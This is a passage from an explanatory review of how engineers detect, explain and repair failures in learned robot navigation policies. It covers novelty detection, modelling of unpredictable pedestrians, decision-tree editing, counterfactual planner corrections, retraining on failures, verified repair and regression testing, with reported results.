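The heatmap is sometimes wrong. In several local dead spots, stray bright areas guided the robot back into the place it was trying to leave. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the recovery rule a memory or smoothing the heatmap over time. In a later addition to the paper, they replaced Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, which weights each location separately so that averaging doesn't dilute a small object. Grad-CAM++ located failures better in the recorded drives, but they report no new robot trials with it.

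### Unfamiliar and unsafe

InFeR treats unfamiliar input as a sign of failure, but the first section showed that the two can come apart:

| | Safe to carry on | Unsafe to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | An empty pavement | Clean glass that looks like an empty pavement |
| **Unfamiliar image** | A brass band on the far side of a square | A person stepping out half a metre ahead |

The chosen failure types were absent from the training data, so the detection rates apply only to the bottom right of the table. The Serve robot's crash through a bus shelter may belong in the top right, in which case a novelty score would have stayed low until the impact.

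*EqC* (2026) makes the same distinction for robot arms. Arms often fail in familiar set-ups because an object slips or small errors build up, and a novelty detector can interrupt an arm that is working well in an unfamiliar scene. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore looks for unfamiliar images over a period of time and combines this with a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next movements.

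False alarms cause problems around people. A robot that suddenly backs up and turns because of a brass band behaves much like the cleaning robot that wiggled in front of an airport queue.

### Keeping further away from unpredictable people

Unfamiliarity can also lie in how somebody walks. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, modified SARL, a crowd-navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning. SARL had trained among simulated pedestrians who follow ORCA, a formula for avoiding collisions. The researchers made three changes, each building on the one before:

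1. They added erratic pedestrians to the training. Each one's movement is (1 − ρ) × the ORCA movement + ρ × a random movement, where ρ is that person's unpredictability. The maximum ρ rose gradually from 0 to 0.5.
2. They trained a separate network to estimate each person's ρ from their recent movements, and gave the estimate to the policy.
3. They changed the reward so that the robot loses points for coming within ρ + 0.2 metres of a person, instead of a fixed 0.1 metres. A perfectly predictable person gets 20 centimetres of space, and somebody with ρ = 0.5 gets 70.

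They tested each version in 100 simulated scenes with up to 20 pedestrians, who followed a mixture of three walking models:

| Version | Runs with a collision | Total collisions | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SARL | 26% | 153 | 17.0% |
| With change 1 | 13% | 39 | 13.5% |
| With changes 1 and 2 | 20% | 84 | 13.1% |
| With all three | 11% | 28 | 10.8% |

Total collisions fell by 82%, but the share of runs with any collision fell by only 58%, which means that much of the improvement came from runs with many collisions. Most of the improvement also came from training with erratic pedestrians, before the robot could tell one person from another. Giving the policy the estimates without changing the reward worsened the results. Pohland and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned patterns specific to the artificial random movements.

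The estimate tells engineers which person the robot is being careful around, which is easier to use than a highlighted patch on an image. However, it measures how far a person's movement departs from ORCA, not how much danger there is. ORCA pedestrians never stand still, so in trials on a small wheeled robot the policy treated people who stood or stopped as unpredictable and gave them more room. This did no harm in those trials, but in a narrow corridor it could leave the robot with nowhere to go, as wider margins did in the earlier freezing example.

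Later work gives policies a more detailed measure of uncertainty. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* uses conformal prediction with limits that keep adjusting as people move. Its policy reached the goal in 96.93% of runs in familiar conditions. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaces the usual circle around a person's predicted position with an ellipse, because a prediction can be much less certain in one direction than in another. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) instead adjusts the policy during a run according to how strongly people react to the robot.

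### Editing a decision tree

Recovery leaves the faulty policy in place, so the same problem can return. Engineers can't easily edit a neural network by hand, because changing one weight affects its output in many situations. *XAI-N* (Roth, Liang and Manocha, 2021) therefore copies a trained policy into a decision tree.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether the space half a metre ahead is occupied. The answers lead to a leaf, an endpoint that specifies a movement. The researchers ran the original policy in a simulator, recorded its inputs and movements, and fitted decision trees to the recordings. The input had 213 numbers, nearly all from a laser-scan map of the robot's surroundings.

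They could then search the tree for faults. To fix freezing, they looked for leaves that stopped the robot when nothing around it was moving. They found 30 such leaves among 311 and changed the action in each to a turn away from the side with more obstacles. The share of runs in which the robot froze fell from 28% to zero.

A second tree had trouble with oscillation, where the robot keeps swinging from side to side:

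| Version | Runs with a crash | Runs with oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | 0% | 100% |
| Decision tree before editing | 67% | 95% |
| Decision tree after editing | 4% | 6% |

Copying the network into a tree raised the share of runs that crashed from zero to two-thirds. Slowing the movements at 11 points in the tree removed the oscillation and most of the crashes. The edited tree still crashed more often than the original network, so an engineer has to compare it with that network as well as with the faulty copy.

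An edit also applies to every situation that leads to the same leaf, including those where stopping was right. To check an edit, engineers can find the moments in recordings of successful runs that lead to the edited leaf, and rerun the drive from there. They should also measure failures other than the one the edit is meant to fix. Roth and colleagues report only the freezing rate for their freezing fix, although they note that freezing helps prevent crashes.

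In a simulated warehouse, another edit stopped a robot from blocking the person it was following, but nearly doubled the robot's average path length, from 9.45 to 17.3. The edit changed 381 leaves, about half of the tree. A change that large is closer to a new policy than a repair, so it needs a full set of tests.

### Correcting a planner through its explanations

Stein, in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (2021), worked with a planner that is easier to correct because its network outputs quantities with a clear meaning. The robot is looking for a goal in a building that it has only partly explored. For each unexplored opening, the network uses a camera image to estimate the chance *P* that the opening leads to the goal, the distance *R* to the goal if it does, and the distance *E* wasted if it doesn't. With *D* as the distance to the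 opening and *N* as the cost of then trying the next best one, the expected cost is

*Q* = *D* + *PR* + (1 − *P*)(*E* + *N*).

Suppose the left-hand doorway has *D* = 5 metres, *P* = 0.8, *R* = 20, *E* = 10 and *N* = 40. Its expected cost is 5 + 16 + 10 = 31 metres. If going right would cost 38 metres, the robot goes left. A counterfactual explanation is that the robot would have gone right if it had estimated the left-hand doorway's chance of success at below 57%.

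Stein's software finds such explanations by adjusting the network's weights in small steps until the planner selects the other route. It then reports the estimates that mattered most. If a person agrees with the correction, the robot keeps the adjusted weights.

Stein tried this on the 50 simulated runs in which the planner had done worst compared with a simple planner that treats all unexplored space as open. A program that knew the full map stood in for the person. Interventions succeeded in 37 runs when the software adjusted only the four most important estimates and in 43 when it could adjust all of them. Average distance fell by about 25% in both cases but was still 9–10% greater than the simple planner's.

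These routes were inefficient rather than unsafe, and it is unclear how well real people would judge the proposed corrections. The explanation also stops at the estimate, so it doesn't show what in the image made the left-hand doorway look promising.

The main risk is that correcting the estimate for one doorway changes the estimates for all the others, because they depend on the same weights. Stein tested each correction only on the rest of the same run. A proper check would compare the estimates before and after the correction on a fixed set of images, then rerun other journeys, especially ones the planner had handled well.

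### Retraining on failures

Retraining can change the policy's behaviour everywhere, but it works with ordinary neural networks and doesn't require anyone to understand them. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AeroRSI*, used it on a simulated drone that follows written directions. Each round of their method goes as follows:

1. Fly the training routes and save several moments before each failure, some just before it and some much earlier.
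2. Return to a saved moment and try other actions. Some come from the policy itself and some from simple rules, such as climbing.
3. Let the current policy finish the flight after each action. Keep an action only if the policy copes with it, and does so again in a second flight.
4. Retrain the policy on these corrections, together with its own movements from successful flights.

This is the action replay described in the section on decisive moments, with the drone's own policy completing each run. Over three rounds, success on test routes rose from 46.4% to 67.5%, and the share ending in a collision fell from 38.6% to 19.1%.

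Skipping the third step and retraining the policy on unchecked rule-based avoidance movements lowered success by 6.6 points. Looking only two actions ahead wasn't enough either. In one case, the actions that seemed best flew the drone towards its target and into a palm tree, while a sharp turn that first lost about six metres led to a successful flight.

Including successful flights in the training data helped limit side effects. Without them, the policy turned more often where nothing was wrong, and collisions were 2.5 points higher after the first round. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) takes a similar precaution by keeping the corrections from earlier rounds in the training data.

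The repair also changed the drone's behaviour in ways that weren't visible in the success rate. Its typical peak altitude rose from 10 metres to 36 because many corrections involved climbing over obstacles. Flights that ran out of time rose from 1.2% to 6.8% of routes. In environments absent from training, success improved by only 9.4 points, compared with about 26 elsewhere. A ground robot repaired in this way could learn to avoid collisions by taking long detours or waiting, so engineers need to measure delay and blocking as well.

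### Patching only the faulty region

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids global changes by using a controller that divides the possible states into cells, with one action per cell. The software works out which states the system could reach, looks for unsafe ones, and searches for a different action in the cell that leads there. If every action in that cell would come too late to help, it goes back a step and tries again. It then patches only the chosen cells and repeats the analysis, because a patch can lead the system into cells it never visited before.

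The repair method was tested on a simulated car following another at constant speed. All five repaired controllers were proven never to hit the car in front from the starting states considered. When the repair software was given in advance the states that made a crash unavoidable, it changed 8.2% of the controller's behaviour on average. Retraining the same kind of controller until it passed an equivalent check changed 96.9%.

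For engineers, this is the strongest of these checks because the proof covers every starting state in the chosen set, whereas tests cover only a sample. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the car, and it covers only failures that somebody has defined as unsafe. A robot with a proof against collisions could still block a doorway, for example. Kresse and colleagues have repaired only systems with a few state variables, so the method is still far from handling a camera-guided robot in a crowd.

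### Checking for new failures

Without a proof, engineers rely on regression tests, which run the old and new policies through the same situations to see whether anything has got worse. Comparing only averages can hide new failures, because a policy that fixes 30 failures and creates 20 new ones still fails less often overall.

Random variation makes new failures hard to identify. Wu and colleagues compared their policy with a rival on 3,005 test routes. Theirs succeeded on 649 routes where the rival failed, and failed on 330 where the rival succeeded. But flying the same policy twice changed the outcome on about a quarter of the routes. If those changes split evenly between gains and losses, about 375 routes would go from success to failure by chance. The 330 losses may therefore be due to chance, while the 649 gains are too many for chance to explain. To find out whether their policy is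 really worse on a particular route, engineers would have to fly it many times with both policies.

Retraining can also move the point where a drone fails. On training routes where the drone failed both before and after the first round of retraining, the two failure points were typically 40 metres apart, compared with 13 metres when the same policy flew twice. A test that restarts just before the old failure point would miss many of the new failures, so engineers should run each route to the end.

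The test situations should include some that were not used in the repair, and several kinds of pedestrian, as in the simulations by Tan and colleagues. They report the worst tenth of delays as well as the average. This matters because a repair could improve the average by saving most people a second while trapping one wheelchair user for a minute.

Recordings can also serve as regression tests. If Starship replays earlier crossings to test the software changes it plans after the Tallinn crash, it should check the green signals as well as the red ones, because a robot that mistakes green for red will stay at the kerb and obstruct people.
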